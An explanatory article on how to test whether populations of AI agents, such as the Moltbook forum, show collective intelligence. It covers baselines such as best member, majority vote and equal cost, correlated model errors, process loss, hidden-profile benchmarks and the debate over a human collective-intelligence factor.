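# Judging whether a society of AI agents can do more than its members: criteria, tests and evidence

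## Agent societies and the claim that a group can exceed its members

An agent society is a lasting population of AI agents that may read and answer one another's messages but do not have to. The best-known example is Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Some people claim that such a population can do things that none of its members can do. This ability is group capability, a level of performance that a group reaches because its members interact and that they do not reach apart. Researchers who study human groups usually call it collective intelligence. The claim is hard to test because thousands of agents on one forum produce a lot of text that looks like cooperation, whether or not any agent uses what another has written.

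### Agents, designed teams and open societies

A large language model is a program trained on a vast quantity of text to produce more text. On its own, it takes an input, returns some text and stops. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools or memory, and chooses its own next actions. The surrounding software describes the situation to the model, carries out the action specified in the reply, such as a web search or a forum post, and returns the result for the next round.

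*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of this kind as able to reason, act, remember and interact with their surroundings. It also contrasts them with the agents in older research on artificial groups, which mostly used multi-agent reinforcement learning. In that method, agents start with no knowledge and learn from rewards, whereas a language-model agent starts with a large stock of knowledge, including a good deal about how people behave with one another. A group of language-model agents can therefore look sociable before any agent has learned anything from another.

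Most research on groups of language-model agents concerns designed teams, in which a designer gives each agent a role, sets a common goal, divides up the task and fixes who speaks when. In ChatDev, for example, the agents develop software in roles and turns chosen in advance. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed multi-agent systems ranging from card-playing programs to robot swarms and found that most had fewer than 20 agents and a single narrow task. The largest, an adversarial simulation called MAgent, can hold up to a million agents but treats them as interchangeable.

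In an open society, nobody makes these arrangements. Li and colleagues list four features of such a society: the agents start and answer conversations without a script, there are enough of them for group dynamics to appear, they can respond to one another over several turns, and outsiders can observe everything they do. The third feature requires only that agents be able to respond to one another, so whether they actually do remains an open question.

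In a designed team, the architecture forces agents to exchange messages, so a poor test result points to the way the members combine their work, and a good one is partly the designer's achievement. In an open society, the exchange may not happen at all; a question may get no reply, for example. Li and colleagues note that if no agent ever reads another's output, a society of any size is equivalent to the same number of independent agents, however capable each one is.

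Artificial societies have grown fast. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compares several, starting with Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 agents that ran for days. Project Sid had about 1,000 agents, and Chirper.ai, a social network for AI accounts, had about 65,000 over months. The paper lists about 2.6 million for Moltbook, but that figure counts registrations.

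### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, though some researchers date its creation to the day before. It works like Reddit (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*). Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts. Other agents vote each post up or down and comment on it, and they can reply to comments, so discussions branch. The feed can rank posts by the score they get from votes. Agents can also subscribe to submolts and follow one another. The site's rules allow humans only to watch.

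The agents run mainly on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant created by the programmer Peter Steinberger. DW reported that it runs on the owner's own device and connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. Most of what it does for an owner is unrelated to a forum, such as looking through an inbox, checking a calendar and sending reminders. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described how an agent joins. The owner sends it a link to a "skill", a file of instructions. The agent follows them to register an account and sends back a link, and the owner then confirms ownership with a tweet.

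A timer, which OpenClaw's documentation calls the heartbeat, brings the agent back afterwards. By default it fires every 30 minutes, or every hour for owners who connect through certain Anthropic logins. Each time, the software prompts the model to read a checklist file and follow it. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a short acknowledgement, which the software discards. The version of Moltbook's skill that Willison examined included an instruction for the agent to add an item to this checklist. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch another file of instructions from moltbook.com and follow it.

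An agent visits the forum at intervals, sees some of what has accumulated, may post, and leaves without waiting for replies. If visits are four hours apart, a question, a reply and a follow-up can take most of a working day, and they happen only if both agents return to the same thread. An agent may also forget what it read on its last visit, because an owner who wants to save money can set every heartbeat to run in a fresh session with no conversation history. The agent then keeps only what it saved in notes.

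Moltbook's size depends heavily on what one counts. On 30 January the home page listed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that five days after Schlicht began work on the site, the claimed population was 1.5 million and there were a little over 124,000 posts. By 6 June the site listed 2,895,874 registered agents and described 206,839 of them as human-verified. Registration is weak evidence of a working agent. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz's account of a database that the site had left exposed, about 17,000 people were behind the first 1.5 million accounts.

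Far fewer agents wrote anything. De Marzo and colleagues found that 184,909 agents posted or commented at least once between 27 January and 6 October 2026, which is about 12% of the 1.5 million and closer to 6% of the June figure. These agents wrote 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments in 33,324 submolts.

The number of agents active on Moltbook each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. Meta agreed on 10 March to buy the site and take its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Decoder reported at the time that existing customers could keep using Moltbook "temporarily". In October the site was still running, with roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of agents a day were becoming active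 for the first time. A finding from February therefore describes a crowded launch and may not apply to the smaller, more settled population that followed.

### Patterns, influence and capability

Writers on Moltbook use words like "collective", "social" and "emergent" for at least three different claims:

- The agents behave in patterned ways as a population.
- The agents influence one another.
- The group can do something that its members cannot.

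Only the last is a claim of group capability, and evidence for either of the others does not establish it.

Patterns in the activity of agent societies are easy to find. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments on a Moltbook post falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, so a post ten hours old gets new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a post one hour old. The pattern held for posts from seven different months, and earlier researchers had found much the same on Twitter. But it describes only total activity, and could arise either among agents that follow one another's arguments closely or among agents that each comment on whatever is new in the feed.

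Influence requires more than interaction, because something one agent writes has to change what another does later. In their study of socialization, Li and colleagues looked for this kind of change, which they define as adaptation that comes from sustained interaction, beyond an agent's own drift and any outside events. In Moltbook's first weeks, they found a stable population with hardly any such adaptation. The average content of a day's posts settled quickly and then barely changed. Individual agents did not adapt to the votes they received or to the agents they exchanged comments with, and the course of their writing seemed to depend on the underlying model or the owner's initial prompt. They call this "interaction without influence".

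Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes an agent that wrote on the forum in the character of a Muslim jurist and whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times. The owner's use of the agent is a simpler explanation for this character than the agent having found a place for itself in a community, which is what a reader who saw only the forum might assume.

Agents can influence one another without the group gaining anything. Ferrarotti and colleagues list the spread of errors and misinformation through a network of agents among the risks of interaction. If one agent makes a confident mistake and persuades the rest, the group does worse than its best member would have done alone. Showing group capability requires a scored task, the group's result, and the results of the same agents working separately. Few studies of Moltbook have all three. In one attempt, the *Superminds Test*, researchers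 post tasks with known answers on the live site.

A little notation makes the differences exact. Ferrarotti and colleagues model a population of *n* agents in which each agent *i* has an internal state *h*. At each step the state changes according to

$$h_i^{(t+1)} = f_i\big(e_i^{(t+1)},\, d_i^{(t+1)}\big), \qquad \big(d_1^{(t+1)},\dots,d_n^{(t+1)}\big) = \phi_t\big(h_1^{(t)},\dots,h_n^{(t)}\big).$$

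*e* is what the agent observes of its environment, and *d* is what reaches it from the other agents. The function *f* turns both into a new state. The function φ determines which information reaches which agent, given all agents' current states. It represents much of the interaction structure, the rules and habits that determine who sees, answers and builds on whose output. On Moltbook, this structure includes the feed ranking, the timing of the heartbeats and each agent's choice of what to open.

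On this model, a society can reduce to separate individuals in two ways. One is that agents don't read each other, so φ delivers nothing from other agents. The other is that φ delivers a great deal but *f* gives the same result whatever *d* contains, so agents are unaffected by what they read. Better feeds and more frequent visits might help in the first case but would not help in the second. In both cases the states can still show strong patterns across the population, since the agents share much of their training and look at similar surroundings. Influence means that *f* varies with *d*. Group capability needs that too, but it also needs a measure of how good the result is, which the equations don't include.

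### Emergence in the modest sense

A property of a group is emergent, in the modest sense, if it comes from interaction among the parts and would not show up in a study of each part alone. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards. Someone could predict this from knowing how each driver reacts to the car in front, but not from watching a single car on an empty road. Philosophers also discuss a stronger kind of emergence, in which even complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions would not be enough to derive the property of the whole, but testing a group of agents does not require that idea.

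Ferrarotti and colleagues use the modest sense of emergence when they describe collective behaviours that one cannot fully explain by analysing the agents or their environment in isolation. Some population patterns fail this test. If every agent on a forum tends to write about identity because their underlying models learned from the same books, one could have predicted the pattern by studying a single agent, and interaction did not produce it. Emergence also does not imply ability, since a rumour that spreads through a population is emergent.

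None of this depends on whether the agents are conscious. A test of group capability compares the quality of outputs, and the scores are the same either way. The subject comes up often around Moltbook, partly because the agents post about it so much. Willison, browsing the site in its first days, found many agents pondering consciousness and identity and classed this as the expected "science fiction slop". Consciousness in the members would not supply the capability either. Two hundred people taking an exam in the same hall are all conscious, but if they don't confer, they know nothing as a group that they don't know separately.

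Underestimating or overestimating what a group of agents can do has practical consequences. Standard tests examine one agent at a time, as Li and colleagues observe. If agents that each hold part of the relevant information can solve a problem together, as Ferrarotti and colleagues think possible, such tests understate what a large deployment could do, for good or harm. Reports of emergence can overstate what a group can do. According to The Decoder, two studies had undercut the early hype about Moltbook by March 2026, finding far fewer agents than the site claimed and no real social interaction among them. A regulator or investor who relied on the site's registration count would have been planning for a group ability that nobody had measured.

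## What a group must outperform

A group's score means little until it stands next to a score for something else. The *Superminds Test* expresses the comparison as an inequality. According to Li and colleagues, a group shows collective intelligence if

$$g(f_1,\dots,f_n,\mathcal{I}) > \max\{f_1(x),\dots,f_n(x)\}.$$

Here *x* is a task, such as an exam question, and *n* is the number of agents. Each $f_i(x)$ is what agent *i* produces on that task alone (*f* had a different meaning in the earlier model of agents' states), and max picks the best of the *n* solo results. On the left, $\mathcal{I}$ is the interaction structure and *g* is what the group produces under it. The comparison requires scores, so the definition assumes a single scale for marking both individual and group answers. Li and colleagues also require that nobody fix a hierarchy or protocol for the group beforehand.

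The inequality covers one task at a time, so a group of agents that satisfies it on one task may not satisfy it on another, although psychologists have found a general factor behind the performance of human groups across many tasks.

The definition also leaves open whether to choose the best member once for the whole test or separately for each question. Suppose a test is half history and half chemistry, and one agent gets all the history right and no chemistry, while another does the reverse. The best member scores 50% over the whole test, but choosing the best member for each question gives a score of 100%, which no group could beat. A reported gap between a group and its "best member" can therefore mean very different things in different studies.

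### Five standards

Researchers have at least five standards to choose from. They run here roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

1. The average member. A group that beats the mean of its members' solo scores is a better bet than a member picked at random. It may still be worse than several of its members.
2. A member picked in advance. Researchers choose one agent or model before they see any results. Beating it shows that the group is more useful than the agent someone would otherwise have used, but the choice may have been a poor one. On Moltbook, where nobody can test every agent separately, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that often power OpenClaw agents, as a stand-in for the best member.
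3. The best member. Beating it supports the claim in the inequality, that the group does better than any one of its members. If researchers identify the best member from the same answers that they use for the comparison, luck pushes its score up, and more so in a large group.
4. A vote of the independent pool. The same agents answer separately, and a program returns the most common answer. A group that beats this vote has gained something from interaction that counting answers would not have given it.
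5. The independent pool at equal cost. Discussion uses computation, so the pool gets extra attempts until it has spent as much as the group. Beating it shows that interaction was a better use of the resources than more separate attempts.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for comparing a group with independent agents at equal token use. It divides the number of tokens (the units of text a model produces) that the group uses by the average number that one independent agent uses. If a group uses 60,000 tokens and a solo attempt averages 10,000, the paper compares the group with six independent agents. The group's first standard is the majority vote of the six. The second, harder standard counts a question as solved if any of the six gets it right. For right-or-wrong questions, this is the same as best-of-N, the highest score among N independent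 attempts.

They also prove that no method of choosing among the six answers can beat the harder standard, because when all six are wrong there is no right answer to choose. A group that beats it has produced right answers that the independent agents did not. Falling short of it is weak evidence against a group, though, because in practice nobody can always tell which of the six answers is right.

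A related proposal gives the single agent the group's whole budget. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, define collaboration gain as

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S},$$

where $\Phi_M$ is the group's performance and $\Phi_S$ is the best that one agent can achieve with the same total resources. A value above 1 means that collaboration added something beyond the extra spending.

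A claim that a group outperforms a single agent with equal resources should specify whether the resource is computation, money or time. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves for an idealised model that one agent can reproduce any multi-agent protocol by playing each agent in turn, with the same total computation up to a constant factor. In principle, a group therefore can't save a large amount of total computation, but it can finish sooner or handle an input too long for one agent. For some tasks, such as following a long sequence of chess moves, several agents can finish much sooner than one could if each takes part of the sequence.

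### Beating the best member without interaction

Suppose three agents each get 70% of questions right, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether the others are. They never see one another's answers. A program collects the answers and takes a majority vote, which is right whenever at least two of the agents are. The chance of that is

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

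The vote is right 78.4% of the time, while the best member is right 70% of the time. Over a long test, this group satisfies the inequality even though its agents never read each other's output. A vote of five such agents would be right 83.7% of the time. If each agent were right only 40% of the time, however, a vote of three would be right just 35.2% of the time, because voting amplifies the members' tendency to be right or wrong.

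Beating the best member establishes group capability only if the gain comes from interaction. If three agents with these abilities scored 78% after a long discussion, they would have done no better than if they had never talked.

The two readings of "best member" give different results in this example. The vote beats the best single agent over the whole test, but it can't beat the best agent on any one question, because it only returns an answer that some agent has already given. At least one of the three agents is right on 97.3% of questions, and the vote gets many of those wrong. For three agents, He and colleagues' harder standard would be this 97.3%.

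### Correlated errors

The gain of 8.4 points depends on the agents' errors being independent. Errors by copies of one model are far from independent, because the copies have the same training and tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose three copies are each right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the rest. Each copy still averages 70%, but the vote scores 97.2% on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, or 73.6% overall. If all three copies always get the same 70% of questions right, the vote scores 70%, the same as a single copy.

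A common way to express the loss is to ask how many independent voters a group is worth. If ρ is the correlation between one agent's being right and another's being right, running from 0 for independent agents to 1 for identical ones, the effective number of voters is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The number of effective voters never exceeds 1/ρ, however large *n* becomes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of only 0.1, whose vote is about as steady as that of ten independent voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximate formula for calculating a vote's accuracy from the number of effective voters. If each of the thousand members is right 70% of the time, the formula gives their vote an accuracy of about 92%, whereas a thousand independent voters would almost never be wrong. Adding a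 million more agents with the same correlation would hardly change the committee's accuracy.

Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared the stock-market predictions of three models from different companies, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. A majority vote of three independent voters with the same individual accuracy, about 60%, would have been right 64.9% of the time. The models' majority vote was right 59.9% of the time. Their correlation was 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

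Market predictions may be unusual, since all three models can read the same news and the outcome is partly chance. But in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models' errors were substantially correlated on ordinary exam questions too. In their data on 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared origins. A group of better models may therefore make less independent errors.

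Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for everyone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which studies panels of models that label text, accounts for this by comparing the real votes with simulated votes from judges who vote independently but face the same mix of easy and hard items. Any shortfall relative to the simulation reflects errors that the real judges share for other reasons.

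Shared errors can even make a majority vote less accurate than the group's best member. When 15 models answered questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), their majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The order of the five standards is therefore only rough, and a study that compares its group only with a majority vote may have chosen a standard that is easy to beat.

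### Process loss

Process loss is how far a group falls short of what its members' abilities would allow. Measuring it requires knowing those abilities. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) met this requirement by making one member of a team an expert.

Each of the four agents in a team gave its own answer before any discussion. The agents then talked for four rounds, in a random order each time, with no assigned roles. Each gave a final answer, and the majority answer counted as the team's. An expert's knowledge could therefore help only if it changed other members' answers.

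One task came from research on human teams. The team imagines it has crashed on the Moon and ranks 15 items by how useful they are for survival. NASA's ranking is the answer key, and the error is the total number of places by which items are out of position. The researchers gave one agent the NASA experts' reasoning about every item. That agent had an average error of 15.0 alone, while its team had an error of 25.1. The team did no better when told who the expert was, with an error of 25.4.

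To test whether discussion itself garbled good information, Pappu and colleagues also gave all four agents the expert reasoning. These teams had an error of 16.2, close to a single expert's. The loss appeared when one agent knew much more than the others, both in this task and in two similar ones. It grew as team size increased from two agents to four and then eight.

The transcripts suggest that teams fall short of their expert because non-experts seek compromise instead of deferring. In one transcript, the expert declined to move a portable heater up the ranking because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task, teams whose non-experts made more such compromises fell further behind their expert (a correlation of 0.55), and teams whose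 non-experts deferred more did better. A second task gave a similar result, and on the third the pattern was not statistically significant. These are correlations, so compromise may partly result from discussions that were already going badly.

An automated search for better instructions reduced the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert alone still did better, at 13.6. The winning instructions told the other agents to copy the expert exactly, which means running several agents to get one agent's answer. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human teams reliably reach the expert's level once they know who the expert is. The agents here were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small, older models, and newer ones might defer more sensibly.

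The researchers also ran teams of stronger and more varied models on 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The table shows the percentage of right answers. For the "expert named" column, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on each question.

| Test | Average member | Vote, no discussion | Team, expert not named | Best member | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
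|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 77.3 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 67.3 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 17.6 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

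The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% against the team's expert. That figure is the relative gap on Humanity's Last Exam between the team's score of 28.0% and the 47.5% of questions that at least one member got right. The best single member scored 29.0%, only one point above the team. Across the five tests, teams without a named expert trailed their best member by 0.5 to 10.5 points. With 100 questions per test, a gap of one or two points could easily be chance, so only the mathematics result is a clear loss to the best member.

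When told which member was the expert, teams beat their best member on four of the five tests. However, the researchers identified the expert by checking which models did best on each question, and a team in ordinary use would not have that information.

The table also shows that, on every test, the team without a named expert did better than a vote among agents that had not talked, by 2 to 14 points. Discussion seems to have recovered some of the performance that a vote loses when one member is much stronger than the rest. But four rounds of discussion take more computation than one round of voting, so this result does not meet the equal-cost standard.

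### Hidden profiles

In most tests, researchers have to estimate what the members could do alone. In a hidden-profile task, they limit it by splitting the facts needed for a decision among the members so that no one has them all. The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985. As *Consilience* (2026) describes it, the shared facts favour a plausible but inferior option, and the right choice becomes clear only when members pool the facts that each holds alone. A 2012 meta-analysis of such studies found that human groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

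*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapted the design for language models. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks, most of them written by GPT-4.1. The researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with one member's share. Agents with one member's share do well below what guessing among three options would give, because the shared facts point to a wrong answer. A vote among agents that don't talk is therefore very easy to beat on these tasks, so the useful comparison is with one agent that has all the facts.

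*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes one of these tasks, in which four agents have to choose a site for storing supplies. They all know that Central Depot is near a highway and has modern loading facilities. Each agent also knows something the others don't: one knows that Bayview Warehouse has lost half its roof, another that flooding threatens Central Depot's foundation, a third that Central Depot's backup generator is destroyed, and the fourth that only Hilltop Storage has a full staff. The right choice is Hilltop Storage. Agents running the small model Qwen3-8B never mentioned the generator or the staff, and all four chose Bayview, including the one that knew about the roof. After the researchers trained the model to share information, the agents mentioned both facts in the first round, and the one that had first recommended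 Central Depot switched to Hilltop Storage.

Failures like this were common. Across 15 models, agents with split facts averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best group, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Human participants also struggled on three of the tasks, going from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents on the same tasks went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts.

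To find out where the agents were going wrong, Li, Naito and Shirado then had every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them, so the problem was that they did not share them. Merely asking GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy only to 46.7% on the three original tasks. In a milder procedure, each agent offers one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the current favourite before anyone decides. This brought GPT-4.1 to 80% on the 18 tasks without telling the agents that their information differed.

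*Silo-Bench* (2026) found a different problem in 1,620 experiments with split information. Its agents communicated actively but failed to combine what they had gathered. The two findings are compatible if the tasks differ in how much work remains after the agents share their facts. HiddenBench's selection rule favours problems that one agent can solve easily when given all the information, so it is unlikely to detect a weakness in joint reasoning.

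By November 2026, groups could reach the full-information level on HiddenBench. He and colleagues divided the facts among four agents running Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and varied what the agents passed to one another. Accuracy was 68.8% after two rounds of debate, in which agents exchanged answers and reasons, and 95.9% when each agent instead forwarded the facts that only it had. In the debates, agents often adopted conclusions that others had drawn from partial facts. Forwarding requires each agent to know which of its facts the others lack, and an agent on an open forum usually would not know this.

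This group also passed the hardest of He and colleagues' standards by outperforming independent agents that had the same total budget but only their own share of the facts. Those agents produced at least one right answer on about 65% of tasks. Forwarding facts therefore gave the group a real capability.

This shows that the group can pool information, but not that it reasons better than its members. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94.2%, compared with 95.9% for the four partly informed agents after they interacted, a difference of about one task in 65. To show better reasoning, a group would have to clearly beat the fully informed agent, and most hidden-profile tasks leave little room for that because this agent is already right nearly every time.

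Agents might also succeed on HiddenBench by a shortcut. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, tested what happens when an agent makes the final decision from a short record of the discussion. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on HiddenBench was 88.2% when the record gave priority to whatever the fewest agents had said. The rule works there because the private facts help and the shared facts mislead. The researchers then wrote 60 new scenarios in which they could make the helpful or the misleading facts either shared or private. Averaged over all arrangements, the same rule scored 64.0%, no better than keeping facts at random, which scored 64.5%.

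## Whether success on one task shows a general group ability

Four agents that pool their facts well on HiddenBench may still be poor at writing software or planning a project together. A separate line of research examines whether groups that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, and it uses "collective intelligence" in a different sense. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) defined the term as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks.

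In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. Psychologists summarise this tendency in a single factor for general intelligence, *g*, on which each person has a score. Woolley and colleagues looked for a matching factor for groups, which they called *c*. According to *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), most researchers on teams had expected no such factor. On the majority view, a team that writes good intelligence reports might be bad at solving equations.

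### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis tests whether a few underlying quantities can account for the correlations among many scores. Suppose five groups each attempt four tasks and get these marks out of ten (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Puzzles | Planning | Estimation | Brainstorming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
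| E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The calculation starts by correlating every pair of columns. Puzzles, planning and estimation correlate at 0.5 with one another, and brainstorming correlates at 0 with all three:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.5&0\\0.5&1&0.5&0\\0.5&0.5&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The next step is to scale the scores on each of the four tasks to a variance of 1 and find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from group to group. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance.) Here the best weights are equal for the first three tasks and zero for brainstorming. The variance of this sum is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The four tasks have a total variance of 4, so this sum, the first factor, explains 50% of it. The next factor is brainstorming alone, which explains 25%.

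The three weights are equal, so the sum of the first three marks ranks the groups on the factor: A has 20, B 18, D 14, E 12 and C 11. If the factor reflects a general ability, this ranking should predict how the groups do on a new task.

A task's loading, which is its correlation with the factor, is 0.82 for each of the first three tasks and zero for brainstorming. So a factor can explain half of the total variance and still be uncorrelated with one of the tasks. The percentage also depends on the number of tasks. With four unrelated tasks, the first factor would still explain 25%. A stricter version of the method counts only the variance that tasks share, and it gives 37.5% for this table.

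### The original studies

Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Every pair of tasks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.28. The first factor explained 43% of the variance and the next explained 18%. In the second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, these figures were 44% and 20%. Under the stricter method, the first factor explained 31% of the variance in the first study and 35% in the second.

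The factor also predicted performance on a task outside the set. In the first study, each group finished by playing checkers against a computer. The groups' *c* scores correlated with their results at 0.52, while their members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, which could be chance with 40 groups. In the second study, the final task was to design a building. More intelligent people did better at this when working alone (a correlation of 0.33), but a group's average intelligence again predicted its result poorly, whereas *c* helped to predict it.

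Across both studies, *c* correlated at 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and at 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. It correlated at 0.26 with the members' average social sensitivity, measured by a test of judging what someone is feeling from a picture of their eyes. Among the groups that wore badges recording who was speaking, those in which a few people dominated the conversation had lower *c* scores (a correlation of −0.41 with the variance in speaking turns). Groups with more women scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test.

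None of these links is strong. Squaring the correlations shows that average intelligence accounts for about 2% of the variation in *c*, social sensitivity for about 7% and turn-taking for about 17%. These are only correlations, so the studies don't show that making people take equal turns would improve a group.

### The dispute over the factor

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. They found that it explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. For example, according to the loadings Rowe, Hattie and Hester list for the first 2010 study, the factor accounts for 53% of the variation in visual puzzles but only 13% in moral reasoning and 10% in brainstorming.

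Credé and Howardson also suspected that two features of the data had inflated the correlations. Some groups seem to have made little effort, and a group that doesn't try will score badly on every task, whatever its ability. The data are also nested, since each group consists of individuals with abilities of their own. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data supported neither explanation and that the critics had misinterpreted the loadings.

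The complaint about low loadings may apply to *g* as well as *c*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester calculated that *c* explained about 30% of the variation in a task on average, across eight sets of results. When 85 students took an ordinary intelligence test, *g* also explained only 30%.

Bates and Gupta raised a different objection in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). They ran three studies with 312 people and found a general factor, *c*, which explained about 40% of the variance in the first study and 50% in the second. However, the members' own IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect. On this account, *c* mostly reflects the members' intelligence.

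The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Bates and Gupta relied heavily on IQ-style items, such as filling in missing letters and completing visual patterns. A group's score on such items should depend on its members' IQ. Planning a shopping trip or judging a moral dilemma gives a group more ways to waste its members' ability.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is the largest analysis in favour of the factor. It pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and the factor explained 44% of the variance, almost the same as in 2010. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the paper reported that how a group worked together was about twice as important as individual skill for predicting *c*. But *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) points out that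 all 22 studies were the Riedl team's own. The analysis left out studies that used other tests, and most of those studies had reached different conclusions.

Results in this field differ considerably depending on who ran the study. According to Rowe, Hattie and Hester, every attempt by Woolley's collaborators to reproduce the factor, *c*, succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The average correlation between members' IQ and *c* was 0.10 in studies by Woolley's circle and 0.32 in independent ones, though few studies of either sort reported it. When Rowe, Hattie and Hester pooled data from 857 groups, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on outside tasks, about half the correlation with checkers performance reported in 2010. Members' average IQ correlated at 0.06 with performance on outside tasks across 366 groups, but earlier and broader reviews had found a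 correlation of 0.28.

Results for groups that communicate by text are also mixed. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) found the factor both in groups that met face to face and in groups that used only text chat. Barlow and Dennis, working independently, did not find it in 86 online groups. Their first factor explained a similar share of the variance, 42%, but they used only three tasks, and a first factor would explain at least 33% even if the three tasks were unrelated. Only half of their correlations were positive.

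Researchers who accept that group scores have a common structure still disagree about how many factors it has. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors fitted their data better than one, though they had only 29 groups. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 1,356 groups in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* and now favour a hierarchy with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

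Human groups that do well on one task probably tend to do somewhat better on others. Of the 171 correlations between tasks that Rowe, Hattie and Hester collected from 12 samples, 163 were positive. But the typical correlation is below 0.3, so a group's score on one task is a weak guide to its score on another. It is also much less clear that this tendency is separate from the ability of the members.

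### Why the factor differs from beating the best member

A group can have a high *c* score without ever doing better than its best member. Suppose every group scores exactly 80% of what its best member would score alone, on every task. Groups with strong members will score higher on every task, so factor analysis will find a large general factor even though every group suffers a process loss. Now suppose every group beats its best member by ten points on every task, but a different group comes top each time. There is then no general factor, although every group has the capability that the *Superminds Test* is meant to detect.

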